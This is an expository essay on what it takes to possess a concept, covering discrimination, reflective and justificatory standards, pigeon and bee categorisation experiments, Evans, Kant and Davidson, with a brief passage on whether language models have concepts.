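# What it takes to possess a concept, and what that implies about whether a machine understands

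## What is it to have a concept, and what are the rival standards?

A concept is a component of thought that can recur in many different thoughts. In *Having Concepts* (2004), Jerry Fodor gives the examples of thinking that this tree is taller than that tree, that some trees are deciduous, and that there was an old woman who swallowed a tree. Philosophers write the concept these thoughts share in capitals, TREE, to distinguish it from the English word and from the plants. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about what must be true of a thinker for it to possess a concept. Some hold that a creature has TREE if it reliably tells trees from other things. Others add that it must recognise trees as trees and be able to notice its own mistakes. Still others require it to know what follows from something's being a tree. The answer affects what we should say about infants, animals,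 and a machine that separates poisonous mushrooms from edible ones without any idea of poison.

Concepts have several uses in thinking. The entry in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes them as elements of deliberate thought that can be recombined. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses the concepts BIRD and FLYING, and can use either again in other thoughts. People also use concepts to sort things into categories, which lets them draw on what they already know. Someone who classes a thing on the lawn as a bird, for example, expects that it may fly off. Much of the dispute about what it takes to possess a concept is about which of these uses a thinker must be capable of, and how well.

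### What kind of thing a concept is

Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations, physical items in the brain that stand for things in the world. Suppose Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and these beliefs cause her to conclude that Dave is taller than Ben. On this view, each belief is a structured symbol built from parts such as DAVE, CATHY and TALLER. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) presents the argument for this view, which is that a finite stock of parts that recombine would explain how people can think an unbounded number of thoughts, and how a process in the brain can also be a piece of reasoning. Critics such as Daniel Dennett reply that people believe countless things they have never formed a symbol for, such as that zebras in the wild do not wear overcoats.

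Other philosophers, including Michael Dummett, identify concepts with abilities. The concept CAT might be the ability to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about cats. Dummett argues that a symbol in the mind needs explaining as much as a spoken word does, so positing one only postpones the question of what understanding is. Opponents answer that a list of abilities leaves unclear how thought can be so productive and what goes on in the mind when someone thinks. Another tradition, going back to Gottlob Frege, treats concepts as abstract objects called senses, or ways of presenting a thing. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name the same man, yet someone can learn something from being told that Orwell is Blair, but not from being told that Orwell is Orwell. Fregeans explain this by saying that the two names differ in sense. But senses neither cause anything nor are caused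 by anything, and Fregeans still need to explain what it literally means to "grasp" one.

These views can be combined. For example, one could classify mental representations by the senses they express. The question of possession arises on all of these views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with creatures that lack language. One can ask whether such a creature has the right kind of representations, has the right abilities, or stands in the right relation to an abstract object.

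### Having a concept, and what makes it that concept

In *Concepts*, Muhammad Ali Khalidi (2023) separates questions that researchers often conflate. Individuation concerns what makes a concept the one it is, such as APPLE rather than ORANGE, while possession concerns what must be true of a thinker who has that concept. He distinguishes both from how children acquire the concept and from what happens in someone's mind when it becomes active on a particular occasion.

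A theory can separate what makes a concept the concept it is (individuation) from what it takes to have that concept (possession). On Fodor's theory, a mental symbol is the concept CAT because of a lawlike causal link between that symbol and cats. The knowledge people use to recognise a cat, or to work out that it is an animal, plays no part in making the symbol that concept. Christopher Peacocke ties the two questions together. He individuates each concept by its possession conditions, so stating exactly what a thinker must do to have a concept also specifies which concept it is. He can still allow for concepts that no human will ever acquire, perhaps because the sun will have ended human life first, since a concept can have possession conditions that no thinker ever satisfies.

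Those who think of concepts as abilities usually begin by asking what it is to possess one. Cristina Meini and Alfredo Paternoster (2005), in *A Bottom-Up Approach to Concept Possession*, attribute this to doubts, inherited from Ludwig Wittgenstein, about whether there is any mental object to individuate. They also begin with possession, partly because they argue that a mental representation counts as a concept only if it works in a certain way, and that describing the representation alone does not show how it works.

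Having a concept also differs from knowing a lot about the thing it refers to. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes a concept of something from a thinker's conceptions of it, which are the stored information the thinker uses to categorise and reason about it. A zoologist and a four-year-old may share the concept ANIMAL even though their conceptions of animals differ enormously.

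To have a concept is to be able to think of things "as such", meaning under that concept and not merely under some other description that happens to fit them. In Fodor's example, a grandmother's favourite animals are dogs. Someone who thinks about Granny's favourite animals is therefore thinking about dogs, but might not know what kind of animal Granny likes. Thinking of the animals as dogs would be a sign that the person has the concept DOG, but thinking of them only as Granny's favourites would not.

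Evidence that a creature has a concept differs from what having the concept consists in. Colin Allen, a philosopher of animal minds, compares such evidence to blood on a suspect's sock, which is good grounds for suspecting murder but isn't what makes someone a murderer. Ricardo Parellada (2021), in *Conceptual Analysis and Empirical Observations of Animal Minds*, doubts that the two can be separated so cleanly in the case of concepts. Parellada argues that saying a pattern of behaviour makes it reasonable to credit an animal with a concept already proposes a way of understanding what an animal concept is.

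### Three standards

Federico Castellano (2018), in *Concepts*, compares an expert who has learned to pick out rotten fruit with a machine built to do the same. The two may behave identically in the same circumstances, but whether both have the concept ROTTEN depends on which standard we use.

According to the **discrimination standard**, reliably telling instances of a concept from non-instances is enough, or nearly enough, for having it. Fodor remarks that cognitive psychologists routinely assume this test without comment. On a weak version, any dependable difference in response counts, so the machine passes along with the expert. Stronger versions restrict how the sorting works. Meini and Paternoster take categorisation as the minimum and also require, among other things, that the creature can pick out the same feature through more than one sense and can use the category "off-line", away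 from the things that normally trigger it.

The **reflective standard** also requires the possessor to recognise an instance as an instance, and so to grasp, or at least register, that its sorting can be wrong. Allen proposes a weak version for animals, which must detect some of their own errors and learn to sort better as a result. Hannah Ginsborg, whose view Castellano discusses, requires a primitive awareness that one's response is appropriate in the light of earlier ones, but not the ability to say why. Donald Davidson asked for far more. He held that nobody can have a belief without the concept of belief, that this concept involves the idea of a truth independent of what anyone believes, and that a creature needs language to have that idea.

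The **justificatory standard** also requires the possessor to know what follows from applying the concept and what would count for or against applying it. The test is whether the candidate can say why the peach is rotten and what follows if it is. On a weak version, the possessor need only be disposed to draw or accept some of the right inferences, such as the step from "she swallowed a tree" to "she swallowed something vegetable". Robert Brandom and John McDowell hold strong versions. They think that reliably saying "that's red" in front of red things does not yet express a concept, because the speaker must be able to use the response in reasoning, as part of a practice of giving and asking for reasons.

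The boundaries between these standards are not sharp. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* says that nobody can reliably sort red things from yellow ones without having the concepts RED and YELLOW, but it means sorting by knowing the difference, which is closer to the reflective standard than to bare discrimination. Davidson's view overlaps with the justificatory standard, since he also held that a belief about a cat requires many other beliefs about what cats are and do.

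### Other labels for the same dispute

Writers on concepts use different names for the opposing camps and draw the lines between them in slightly different places. Khalidi uses "minimalism" for theories that require only discriminatory abilities and certain abilities to combine concepts, and "intellectualism" for theories that require language and higher cognition. Minimalism is close to the discrimination standard, but it requires more than sorting because it includes the ability to combine. Intellectualism includes the strong reflective and justificatory views. Neither label fits the weak versions of those views well, since a creature without language could satisfy them by correcting its own errors and drawing simple inferences.

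"Concept pragmatism" is Fodor's term for any view on which having a concept is a matter of knowing something or knowing how to do something, typically how to sort and how to infer. Fodor finds it in the behaviourism of W. V. Quine and B. F. Skinner and equally in Gilbert Ryle, Wittgenstein and Davidson. Castellano applies the term just as widely, both to modest accounts on which concepts are capacities for re-identifying and classifying things and to the accounts of Brandom and McDowell. A minimalist and an intellectualist can therefore both be concept pragmatists while disagreeing about which abilities matter. Fodor rejects all these views because he holds that having the concept DOG is nothing more than being able to think about dogs as such.

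### Why the choice matters

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody can know that the sun is a star without being able to think it, and nobody can think it without the concept STAR. A creature that lacks the concept therefore lacks the belief and the knowledge too. The rival standards for having a concept rarely give different results for adult humans, because most adults can sort examples, notice mistakes and offer some reason. Infants, animals and machines can have some of these abilities without the others, so for them the choice of standard matters more.

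Psychologists credit very young children with concepts on fairly slight behavioural evidence. Khalidi describes an experiment by Liu, Brooks and Spelke (2019) in which three-month-olds looked longer at someone pursuing a goal inefficiently than at someone pursuing it efficiently. The experimenters took the longer looking as a sign of surprise and attributed the concepts CAUSE, COST and GOAL to the infants, while admitting that they could not tell how richly infants represent any of these. Two-year-olds also infer causes, and distinguish causation from correlation when they intervene on things. Between the ages of three and five, children ask more about function when asking about unfamiliar artifacts and more about where the thing lives when asking about unfamiliar animals, though they may be unable to state the difference that guides them. By a weak discrimination standard, three-month-olds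 already have concepts, but by Brandom's standard it is doubtful whether even a five-year-old who cannot explain the distinction does.

Khalidi suggests two reasons why psychologists so readily credit children with concepts. The first is that children live in the same world as adults and respond to the same things in it. The second is that nearly all of them will become competent speakers with the full adult concepts. This second reason does not apply to other species, since a monkey will not become a speaker.

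Animal researchers often use "concept" to mean only that an animal's responses generalise across a category, or that it can learn an abstract relation such as same and different. Castellano imagines a cat trained to hold up a sign with the word "dog" when, and only when, it meets a dog. The cat's behaviour tracks dogs perfectly, but tree rings track age just as well, and Castellano sees no reason yet to conclude that the cat represents dogs as dogs. Better data on the cat's accuracy would not settle this. Parellada points out that Davidson accepted that many animals discriminate between kinds of prey and learn from their individual mistakes, but still denied that they have beliefs.

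This dispute is about more than the word "concept", because philosophers who disagree about concepts also disagree about how to explain thought and behaviour. Speaking of "concepts₁" and "concepts₂" would not settle that disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers this relabelling for the related dispute over what kind of thing concepts are, and objects that the same move would turn a disagreement about moral goodness into a verbal one.

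*How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) discusses whether machines have concepts alongside the older questions about animals and infants. The most discussed machines are language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) considers the requirement that a concept can be applied correctly or incorrectly. Some philosophers hold that it is enough if other people can judge the applications right or wrong, and language models plausibly meet that condition. The reflective standard would require the model itself to detect its errors.

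Testing a machine is also harder than testing a person. Someone who can define a haiku accurately probably understands what one is. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that people misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways, so a few good answers rule out most misunderstandings. If a model can misunderstand haiku in ways that no person does, the same answers rule out much less.

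## Is it enough to tell things apart reliably?

On the discrimination standard, reliable sorting is enough for having a concept. The standard is attractive because experimenters can test it. They reward a subject for responding to examples of a category, then watch how it responds to new ones. The subject does not have to speak, so the same method works for an infant, a pigeon or an adult. The standard also fits existing practice in psychology. Fred Keller and William Schoenfeld, in their behaviourist textbook *Principles of Psychology* (1950), treated a concept as generalisation within a class of things and discrimination between classes. Research on adults also relies on sorting. Khalidi lists categorisation, recognition and discrimination, along with inference, as the usual tasks in experiments on concepts.

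Another argument that telling things apart is enough starts from the fact that most people cannot say what all trees, or all games, have in common. Gilbert Ryle called such concepts "polymorphous", and Lea and Wills (2008), in *Use of multiple dimensions in learned discriminations*, remark that people use them fluently anyway. If having the concept TREE required a definition, hardly anyone would have it. But people can pick out trees, bare or in leaf, near or far, so one might conclude that having the concept consists in that ability.

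### Pigeons that find people, trees and water

In *Complex Visual Concept in the Pigeon* (1964), Richard Herrnstein and Donald Loveland applied this test to birds. They showed five pigeons more than 1,200 colour slides, about 80 per session. Roughly half the slides contained at least one person. The people varied in age, dress, posture and distance from the camera, and were often partly hidden by other objects. Pecking a key sometimes brought food if the slide contained a person, but never if it did not. The pigeons became accurate within a few sessions and responded correctly to new slides. The researchers looked for a simple difference in colour between the two groups of slides and found none. According to Dittrich and Adam (2010), Herrnstein and Loveland suggested that the birds learned so easily because they already had the concept PERSON and only had to apply it to photographs.

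Herrnstein, Loveland and Cable (1976), in *Natural Concepts in Pigeons*, extended the method to trees, water and one particular woman, whom Cable photographed over about a year. Eleven pigeons each worked with one category. Each category had at least 1,600 photographs, half of them containing the target, which might be small, distant or off to one side. The water ranged from the Atlantic seen from the air to obscure puddles, and many of the pictures without water contained something shiny, smooth or blue. Pecking at a picture with the target earned food at irregular intervals, while pecking at any other picture earned nothing and delayed the next picture.

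After about 75 sessions, the experimenters ran ten sessions using only new pictures. They ranked the pictures by how fast each bird had pecked at them, ignoring pecks that came after the first food reward, since the food itself might have speeded the bird up. From the ranking they calculated an index:

ρ = U / (n₊ × n₋)

Here n₊ is the number of pictures with the target and n₋ the number without. U is the number of pairs, one picture of each kind, in which the bird pecked faster at the picture with the target. Perfect sorting gives a score of 1, and random pecking gives about 0.5. With 40 pictures of each kind there are 1,600 pairs, so a score of 0.85 means the bird ranked 1,360 of them correctly. The average scores were 0.853 for trees and 0.790 for both water and the woman, and the birds sorted clearly better than chance in 103 of 108 sessions. Most birds in the tree experiment also correctly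 rejected a picture of celery and one of a vine climbing a wall, so they were not just pecking at anything green and leafy. Herrnstein and colleagues concluded that each experiment had demonstrated a concept.

### Paintings and breast tissue

A painter's style is harder to point to than a tree. In *Pigeons' discrimination of paintings by Monet and Picasso*, Watanabe, Sakamoto and Wakita (1995) trained pigeons to respond to one artist's paintings and not the other's. Rozdzenski (2018), in *Picasso, Monet and Pigeons*, reports that there were eight birds. Each learned from ten paintings by each artist until at least 90 per cent of its responses went to the rewarded artist's paintings on two successive rounds. This took between 6 and 22 rounds.

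Watanabe and his co-workers then altered the pictures to find out which features the birds were using. Monet and Picasso differ in colour, so the researchers showed the paintings in shades of grey. Picasso's edges tend to be sharper, so the researchers blurred them. The pigeons still told the artists apart. They also coped with mirror images and, less well, with paintings turned upside down. They responded correctly to new works by Monet and Picasso, and tended to group Cézanne with Monet and Braque with Picasso.

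The same method succeeded with some medical images and clearly failed with others. *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers of Pathology and Radiology Breast Cancer Images* (Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues, 2015) describes training four pigeons on colour microscope images of breast tissue. Each bird pecked one of two coloured buttons to classify the tissue as benign or malignant. At each of three magnifications, it learned from 24 images and later saw 24 new ones. Any answer to a new image earned food, so the birds could not learn the right answers during testing. At the lowest magnification, accuracy rose from 50 per cent to 85 per cent in 15 days of training. On the first day of testing, the birds scored 87 per cent on familiar images and 85 per cent on new ones.

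Another four pigeons searched mammograms for tiny calcium deposits, which can indicate cancer. Over the last four days of testing they averaged 84 per cent on familiar images and 72 per cent on new ones, so the skill transferred less well. Birds that had to judge whether a lump in a mammogram was malignant, which is difficult even for radiologists, did not transfer the skill at all. After 80 days of training, two of the four had reached about 80 per cent on the training images and the other two only about 60 per cent. On the first day of testing, the group scored 71 per cent on familiar lumps and 50 per cent on new ones, no better than guessing. Levenson and colleagues concluded that these birds had memorised the training images. Tests on familiar images alone would have made the better performers seem moderately good at recognising malignant lumps.

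### Which property are the birds tracking?

A pigeon that sorts pictures correctly must be responding to something that goes along with the target category in the pictures it has seen, but the result does not show what. A bird that pecks at pictures of people might be responding to people, faces, clothing, skin-coloured patches, or a loose combination of these. It might not connect the pictures with people at all. Bovet and Vauclair (2000) point out that success in sorting slides does not prove that an animal understands what the slides represent. Photographs are also so complex that experimenters cannot easily alter one property and leave the rest alone (Cook, Wright and Drachman 2013). Image classifiers present the same problem, because they can score well by relying on accidental cues.

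Transfer tests help because rival explanations predict different results. If the pigeons had relied only on colour, they would have failed with grey paintings. If they had only memorised the pictures, they would have failed with new ones, as they did with the lumps. But a bird may pass different tests in different ways. A pigeon that uses both colour and sharpness can rely on sharpness when the colour is gone and on colour when the picture is blurred. Passing both tests therefore rules out reliance on either cue alone, but not on the two together.

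In *Learning an Artist's Style*, Vokey and Tangen showed how simple such a mixture of cues could be. They trained a computer model on the paintings Watanabe used. The model represented part of each painting as 30,000 numbers, recording the red, green and blue in every pixel. A statistical procedure then found a set of broad patterns of light and colour that could be added together in different proportions to rebuild the training images. A simple linear rule predicted the artist from those proportions. The model handled the grey, blurred, reversed and inverted paintings much as the pigeons had. When trained to favour Monet, it also ranked Cézanne above Braque. Its predictions depended mostly on about eight of the patterns. Vokey and Tangen showed that the birds' whole record, including their success with new painters, is compatible with sensitivity to a few statistical properties of images,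 though they did not establish that pigeons use the same patterns.

Other evidence suggests that birds often do rely on a small part of the available information. Lea and Wills review an experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish male from female human faces, mostly by texture. In another, pigeons sorted artificial "seeds" that differed in five equally informative ways. One of the five never influenced the birds' choices, though they could learn to use it when it was the only clue. Pigeons can also sort a new picture correctly because it resembles ones they have seen. They can remember more than 1,800 images. After learning to find people in photographs, they can still sort familiar pictures that have been cut into small squares and shuffled. They do much worse with shuffled pictures that are new to them, which suggests that they store details of individual photographs as well as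 anything general about people.

Better experiments can eliminate more of these possibilities, but they will never leave just one, because any set of test pictures is finite and many properties will divide it in the same way. Suppose a pigeon pecks at people and ignores trees, dogs and cars. Its record fits PERSON, but it also fits PERSON OR SHOP DUMMY until someone shows it a dummy. If it then pecks at the dummy, we can say either that it has misapplied PERSON or that it has correctly applied the broader category. Some properties coincide so closely that no test on real cases could separate them. In W. V. Quine's example, every creature with a heart also has kidneys, so anyone who perfectly sorts creatures with hearts has also perfectly sorted creatures with kidneys. The experiments add another coincidence, since the pictures that contain the target are also the ones that bring a reward.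 *Pigeon nidopallium caudolaterale, entopallium, and mesopallium ventrolaterale neural responses during categorisation* (Anderson, Parra and colleagues, 2020) reports recordings from a brain area comparable to the mammalian prefrontal cortex, where activity reflected categorisation driven by reward.

A defender of the discrimination standard can reply that this is only a limit on what experimenters can find out. The pigeon either would or would not peck at a shop dummy, even if nobody ever shows it one, and perhaps the concept depends on everything the bird would do. This answers the worry about finite tests, but it does not help with hearts and kidneys. It also makes the standard very demanding if "reliably" means without error, since people mistake dummies for people too. If some errors are allowed, something other than the sorting must determine which responses are errors. In the laboratory,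 the experimenter determines this by choosing when to give food. The defender could instead say that evolution, or the causal history of the bird's brain state, determines what the state represents. That may be correct, but then the sorting alone does not explain why the bird has PERSON rather than some neighbouring concept.

### Using different evidence for the same thing

Someone could learn to pick out distributors from a pile of car-engine parts by their shape and still have no idea what a distributor is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition*, Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Hauser conclude from this example that the ability is not enough for having the concept DISTRIBUTOR. A minimalist could say that the person has a different concept, something like THING OF THIS SHAPE. Even so, success at the task would not show that the person has the concept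 the experimenter had in mind.

A test that requires only discrimination is also very easy to pass. A nerve in the stomach wall distinguishes a full stomach from an empty one by firing when the stomach stretches, and iron distinguishes damp air from dry by rusting. Honeybees can tell Picasso's paintings from Monet's, according to *Honeybees can discriminate between Monet and Picasso paintings* (2013). Few people would say that the nerve has the concept FULL or that the bee has the concept CUBIST. Moderate minimalists therefore treat discrimination as a starting point and add requirements that a creature without language could still meet.

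Allen and Hauser hold that having a concept requires a representation that does not depend on any one way of perceiving the thing. An animal with a concept should be able to gather information about an instance from various perceptual inputs and use it in a range of activities. It should also be able to change what it takes as evidence of an instance. A person who learns that the figure in a shop window is a dummy stops treating its human outline as a sign of a person, but goes on thinking about people as before.

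Allen and Hauser describe a test of this kind for vervet monkeys. When an infant vervet gives an alarm cry, its mother looks towards it and other females look towards the mother. Suppose an experimenter played a recording of the cry after the infant had died. The sound would be the same, so an unusual response from the mother would be some evidence that she had a concept of death and no longer took the cry to mean what it had before. Allen and Hauser admit that the experiment would be unethical. It would also be hard to interpret, because the mother might react oddly just because she had not heard the cry for some time. A field experiment on Diana monkeys gives less dramatic evidence of a representation that does not depend on one particular sound. Males and females give different-sounding alarm calls for the same predator, and Klaus Zuberbühler and his colleagues found that the monkeys treat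 the two calls as equivalent.

The stomach nerve fails this requirement because it has one kind of input and always responds to it in the same way. An abacus fails too because it takes in no evidence. The pigeons are harder to judge because most of the experiments gave them one kind of picture and one kind of response. They can learn to use new cues. When Levenson and colleagues heavily compressed the tissue images, the accuracy of a second group of four birds, trained on single-colour images, fell from 94 to 73 per cent, but it reached 90 per cent after further training with food. The birds might have changed what they counted as evidence for the same category, or they might have learned to sort by something new.

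To tell these apart, we have to look at how the new cue affects other behaviour. Suppose a dog hides, trembles and refuses food at any sign of a visit to the vet. If it learns that a certain bag also means the vet, and immediately does all three when it sees the bag, the bag has probably become evidence for something the dog already represented. If it has to learn each reaction to the bag separately, there is less reason to think so. This gives the requirement a principled basis, because a single representation shared by several cues and activities would explain why one lesson affects them all. The requirement does not exclude every simple animal. A foraging bee can find nectar by colour, by scent or by following another bee's dance, and it can use what it learns to fly to the flowers and to dance for others.

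### Recombining concepts

A concept such as TREE can recur in many different thoughts. Gareth Evans made this a requirement in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). According to his Generality Constraint, whoever can think that *a* is F must also be able to think that *a* is G, for every property G they have a conception of, and that *b* is F, for every other individual *b* they can think about. Evans's reason was that a thought such as "John is happy" exercises two abilities, one for thinking about John and one for thinking of something as happy. Someone who has these as separate abilities can use each without the other. Twenty such abilities, ten for individuals and ten for properties, would therefore allow a hundred thoughts.

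Evans limited this to sensible combinations, so a thinker need not be able to think that Julius Caesar is a prime number. The constraint is still severe, because it requires every sensible combination. A creature that could think of each of its companions as dangerous, but could think of only all but one as asleep, would fail it.

Peter Carruthers defends a weaker version in *Invertebrate Concepts Confront the Generality Constraint (and Win)* (2009). He requires only that each concept be able to combine with some others, and he argues that honeybees meet this condition. A bee can learn from a dance that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive. It can also represent nectar in other places, and other things, such as pollen, in the same place. It also makes simple inferences. If the bee is at the hive, it infers that the nectar is 200 metres north of here, and it flies north if it wants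 nectar. Carruthers thinks the demand for unlimited recombination reflects a human talent for idle and creative speculation, and that a creature could have concepts without this talent.

Baboons may combine concepts in a richer way. They recognise individuals, keep track of their families and ranks, and quickly adjust to the consequences for others when two animals swap ranks. Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth argue that a baboon could hardly store all these relations one by one, since there are thousands of pairs and tens of thousands of threesomes. They take this as evidence that baboons think in something like a language. The philosopher Elisabeth Camp replies, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a system more like a map or a diagram could also represent these relations. A map's parts can also be arranged in many ways, so evidence that an animal recombines concepts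 does not show that its thoughts have the form of sentences.

The stomach nerve has nothing to recombine, but any digit can appear in any column of the abacus, and a user who can set 27 can also set 72. In that respect the abacus is more systematic than a bee. But its beads stand for numbers only because people treat them that way, and the abacus doesn't use their arrangement, whereas a bee uses its representation of nectar to guide its flight. Recombination therefore has to be required in addition to the earlier conditions. It also doesn't settle where the boundary lies. Evans's version draws a clear line but excludes almost every animal. Carruthers's version admits the bee, but leaves it unclear why a creature with four possible combinations should have concepts if a creature with two separate reflexes does not.

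### Thinking about what is not there

Camp proposes a different boundary in *Putting Thoughts to Work* (2009). She considers a dog that treats each of three other dogs, at different times, as a playmate, a threat or a hunting partner. The dog can respond in nine ways, combining three individuals with three roles, so there is some real recombination. But its immediate situation determines which response occurs. It takes one dog as a threat when that dog growls, and another as a playmate when that one crouches to play. If it can never represent the first dog as a hunting partner except when the two are about to hunt, then its abilities combine only when its current situation prompts that combination.

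Camp argues that conceptual thought also requires stimulus independence. A thinker must be able to entertain many of the thoughts its abilities could produce when it isn't facing the situations they are about. Meini and Paternoster's demand for "off-line" use of a category is similar. Camp's requirement does not depend on language, because an animal can show that it is thinking about something absent by acting to bring it about. Chimpanzees strip the leaves from twigs and use the twigs to fish for termites inside a nest. In the Goualougo area of Central Africa, a chimpanzee whose first attempt fails may make a second tool to widen the hole and then go back to fishing. This sequence is hard to explain unless the chimpanzee represents termites it cannot yet see.

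This requirement excludes the stomach nerve, whose signal depends on the present state of the stomach. It also excludes the dog as Camp describes it, although real dogs may be more capable. The bee is a borderline case. It can represent flowers that are far away, but it needs another bee's dance in the dark hive to trigger the representation, and it uses the representation for little besides foraging. Chimpanzees and people can use a representation for many more purposes.

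Apart from excluding bees, there is a good reason to require that a creature can represent absent things, because this lets it plan and look for means to an end, which it could not do by responding only to what it perceives. Still, stimulus independence comes in degrees. Something usually prompts even a human thought, as when a clock reminds someone of lunch. The degree depends on how many different things can prompt the thought and how many uses the thinker can make of it, and Camp's argument sets no minimum for either.

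### Green as a colour

Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels ask for something more specific. In *Animal Minds and the Possession of Concepts* (2007), they distinguish nonconceptual, conceptual and propositional representations, and argue that some animals, including grey parrots and apes, have reached the conceptual level. Their main example is Alex, an African grey parrot whom the biologist Irene Pepperberg trained to answer spoken questions about objects. When Pepperberg showed him a green key, Alex could name its colour if she asked "What color?" and its shape if she asked "What shape?" The key looked the same each time, so its appearance alone cannot explain his different answers.

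Newen and Bartels therefore set two requirements for having the concept GREEN. An animal needs some mechanism, beyond its response to green itself, that can direct it to an object's colour and away from its other properties. It must also represent green as a colour, one value on the same scale as red and blue. Alex gave further evidence of this when Pepperberg showed him two objects and asked what was the same about them. For a red block and a red key, he said "color" rather than "red".

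The pigeons that sorted paintings and the bees that sorted Monet from Picasso have not met this standard. They learned one way of dividing the pictures, and nobody asked them to divide the same pictures in another way. An abacus represents each digit in contrast to the others, but it cannot direct itself to one property of an object rather than another. A simple machine could satisfy the first requirement, though. A sorting machine with a colour sensor, a shape sensor and a switch would give different answers about the same green key depending on how someone set the switch. Possessing the concept would then depend on the second requirement, and it is hard to say what would show that an animal represents green *as* a colour, beyond more of the behaviour that Alex displayed.

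That requirement still has some merit. Part of being green all over is not being red all over, and a creature that didn't grasp this would have an odd concept of green. It is less clear how to extend the idea to concepts like PERSON and TREE, which have no obvious scale like the one GREEN shares with the other colours. The evidence from Alex may also be a special case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that concepts found in animals trained to use symbols are products of the training. Alex spent years learning to answer questions about colour and shape, while a wild parrot that chooses ripe fruit by its colour may never need to represent colour in general.

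## Must one recognise a thing as an instance of the concept?

The requirement that a parrot represent green as a colour, and not just respond to green things, resembles one that Immanuel Kant made in 1762. Kant was replying to Georg Friedrich Meier, who had argued that animals have simple concepts of particular things and features, but not abstract concepts. As Jacob Browning explains in *Meier, Reimarus and Kant on Animal Minds*, Meier thought that distinguishing one thing from another already requires a concept of some kind. His dog made a joyful movement whenever he looked at it, and Meier inferred that it could tell his face from the rest of his body. He also cited a cow that had watched someone open the door to its feed and learned to lift the bolt with its horn.

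Kant discussed whether an ox has a distinct concept of its stall. By Meier's reasoning it does, because it clearly represents the door, which is a distinguishing feature of the stall. Kant replied that the ox would also have to recognise the door as a feature of the stall. In his view, only a being that can judge that this door belongs to this stall has the concept, and he thought no animal could do this. He made the reply in *Die falsche Spitzfindigkeit der vier syllogistischen Figuren*, an essay mainly about logic, which opens by defining judgement as the comparison of a thing with something taken as a feature of it.

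Kant then distinguished two ways of telling things apart. A creature differentiates things *physically* when different representations drive it to different actions, and *logically* when it recognises that one thing is not the other. An ox that enters its own stall and walks past the next one has differentiated the stalls physically. To differentiate them logically, it would have to judge that the next stall is not its own. Kant held that such judgements depend on "inner sense", his term for the ability to make one's own representations the objects of one's thought.

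In *What Do Animals See?*, Sacha Golob says that someone who recognises a door as a door must accept what follows from its being one, or else reconsider whether it is one. They take these connections to rest on facts about the door rather than on their own habits of association, so they expect the connections to hold for other observers. They also understand that other buildings could have doors. Golob allows that much of this awareness may be tacit. The contrast with association matters for the question of error, because an ox that associates the door with hay may find no hay, but its association was not a claim about the stall and so could not be false.

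Hermann Samuel Reimarus, whose work on animal instincts influenced Kant, argued that Meier had it backwards, because even picking out an object requires abstract concepts. Part of his evidence was a patient who gained sight through surgery and could not tell the bodies in a painting apart until eight weeks later. But this shows only that people learn to see objects in pictures, not that the learning consists in acquiring abstract concepts. Pigeons also need practice before they can sort photographs.

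Scholars disagree about how much awareness Kant thought animals have. Golob thinks the ox sees the door clearly, though not as a door. Others think Kant allowed animals only a confused awareness of things. Browning argues that in the early 1760s Kant denied them consciousness because he made consciousness depend on judgement. *Kant on Consciousness in Animals* defends a similar reading, while *Kant on Animal Consciousness* argues that Kant's claims leave room for perceptual awareness in animals. Later texts grant animals more awareness than the 1762 essay does. In *Animals and Objectivity*, Colin McLear cites a logic text based on Kant's lectures, according to which animals are acquainted with objects but do not "cognize" them. In a letter of 1789, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant*, Kant imagines himself as an animal. His representations might follow one another by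 association and affect his desires, and he might be conscious of each, without being aware of his own existence. On all these readings, the ox cannot judge, so the dispute about awareness does not affect Kant's point about concepts.

### Davidson's argument from error

Kant's ox fails because it cannot judge. Donald Davidson argued that judging requires still more, namely an understanding of what it is to be wrong. His argument runs roughly as follows:

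1. To have a concept, a creature must be able to have beliefs that involve it.
2. To have a belief, it must grasp that it may be mistaken.
3. To grasp that it may be mistaken, it must have the concept of belief.
4. To have the concept of belief, it must have language.
5. Therefore, a creature without language has no beliefs and no concepts.

In an example Parellada quotes, Davidson believes there is a coin in his pocket and is surprised to find none. He comes to believe that his earlier belief did not match the facts, which shows that he has the idea of a reality independent of what he believes. Davidson thought that a creature without this idea might react to the empty pocket, but would not have had a belief about the coin.

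The step from the concept of belief to language rests on an analogy. In *Rational Animals* (1982), Davidson observes that someone fixed to one spot could not work out how far away many objects are, but someone who can move can triangulate by sighting an object from two places. He suggests that the idea of an objective world also requires two points of view. Two creatures respond to the same thing and to each other, and by communicating they can discover that one of them is wrong about it. Davidson admits he cannot prove that communication is the only route to the idea of objective truth, though he has no idea what another route would be. John McDowell sets a comparably strong requirement, that a thinker be able to reflect on its reasons.

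The coin example does not show that error requires the concept of belief. Suppose a dog expects food in its bowl and finds the bowl empty. It needs to represent the bowl as full and then as empty, and something in it must respond to the conflict. It does not need to represent its earlier expectation as an expectation. Davidson could reply that by surprise he means discovering that one's belief was false. But then he has to show that every believer can be surprised in this demanding sense, and the example shows only that adults can.

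Elisabeth Camp objects that young children have concepts before they understand false belief. In the standard test, a child watches a doll put a marble in a basket and leave. Another doll moves the marble to a box, and the experimenter asks where the first doll will look for it. Most three-year-olds point to the box, where the marble really is, while most five-year-olds point to the basket. Three-year-olds also have trouble with their own past mistakes. In an experiment that Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington reported in 1988, children saw a sweet packet and discovered that it held pencils. When the experimenters asked what they had first thought was inside, many three-year-olds answered "pencils". Yet these children talk about dogs, marbles and pencils, and it would be strange to deny that they have beliefs about such things.

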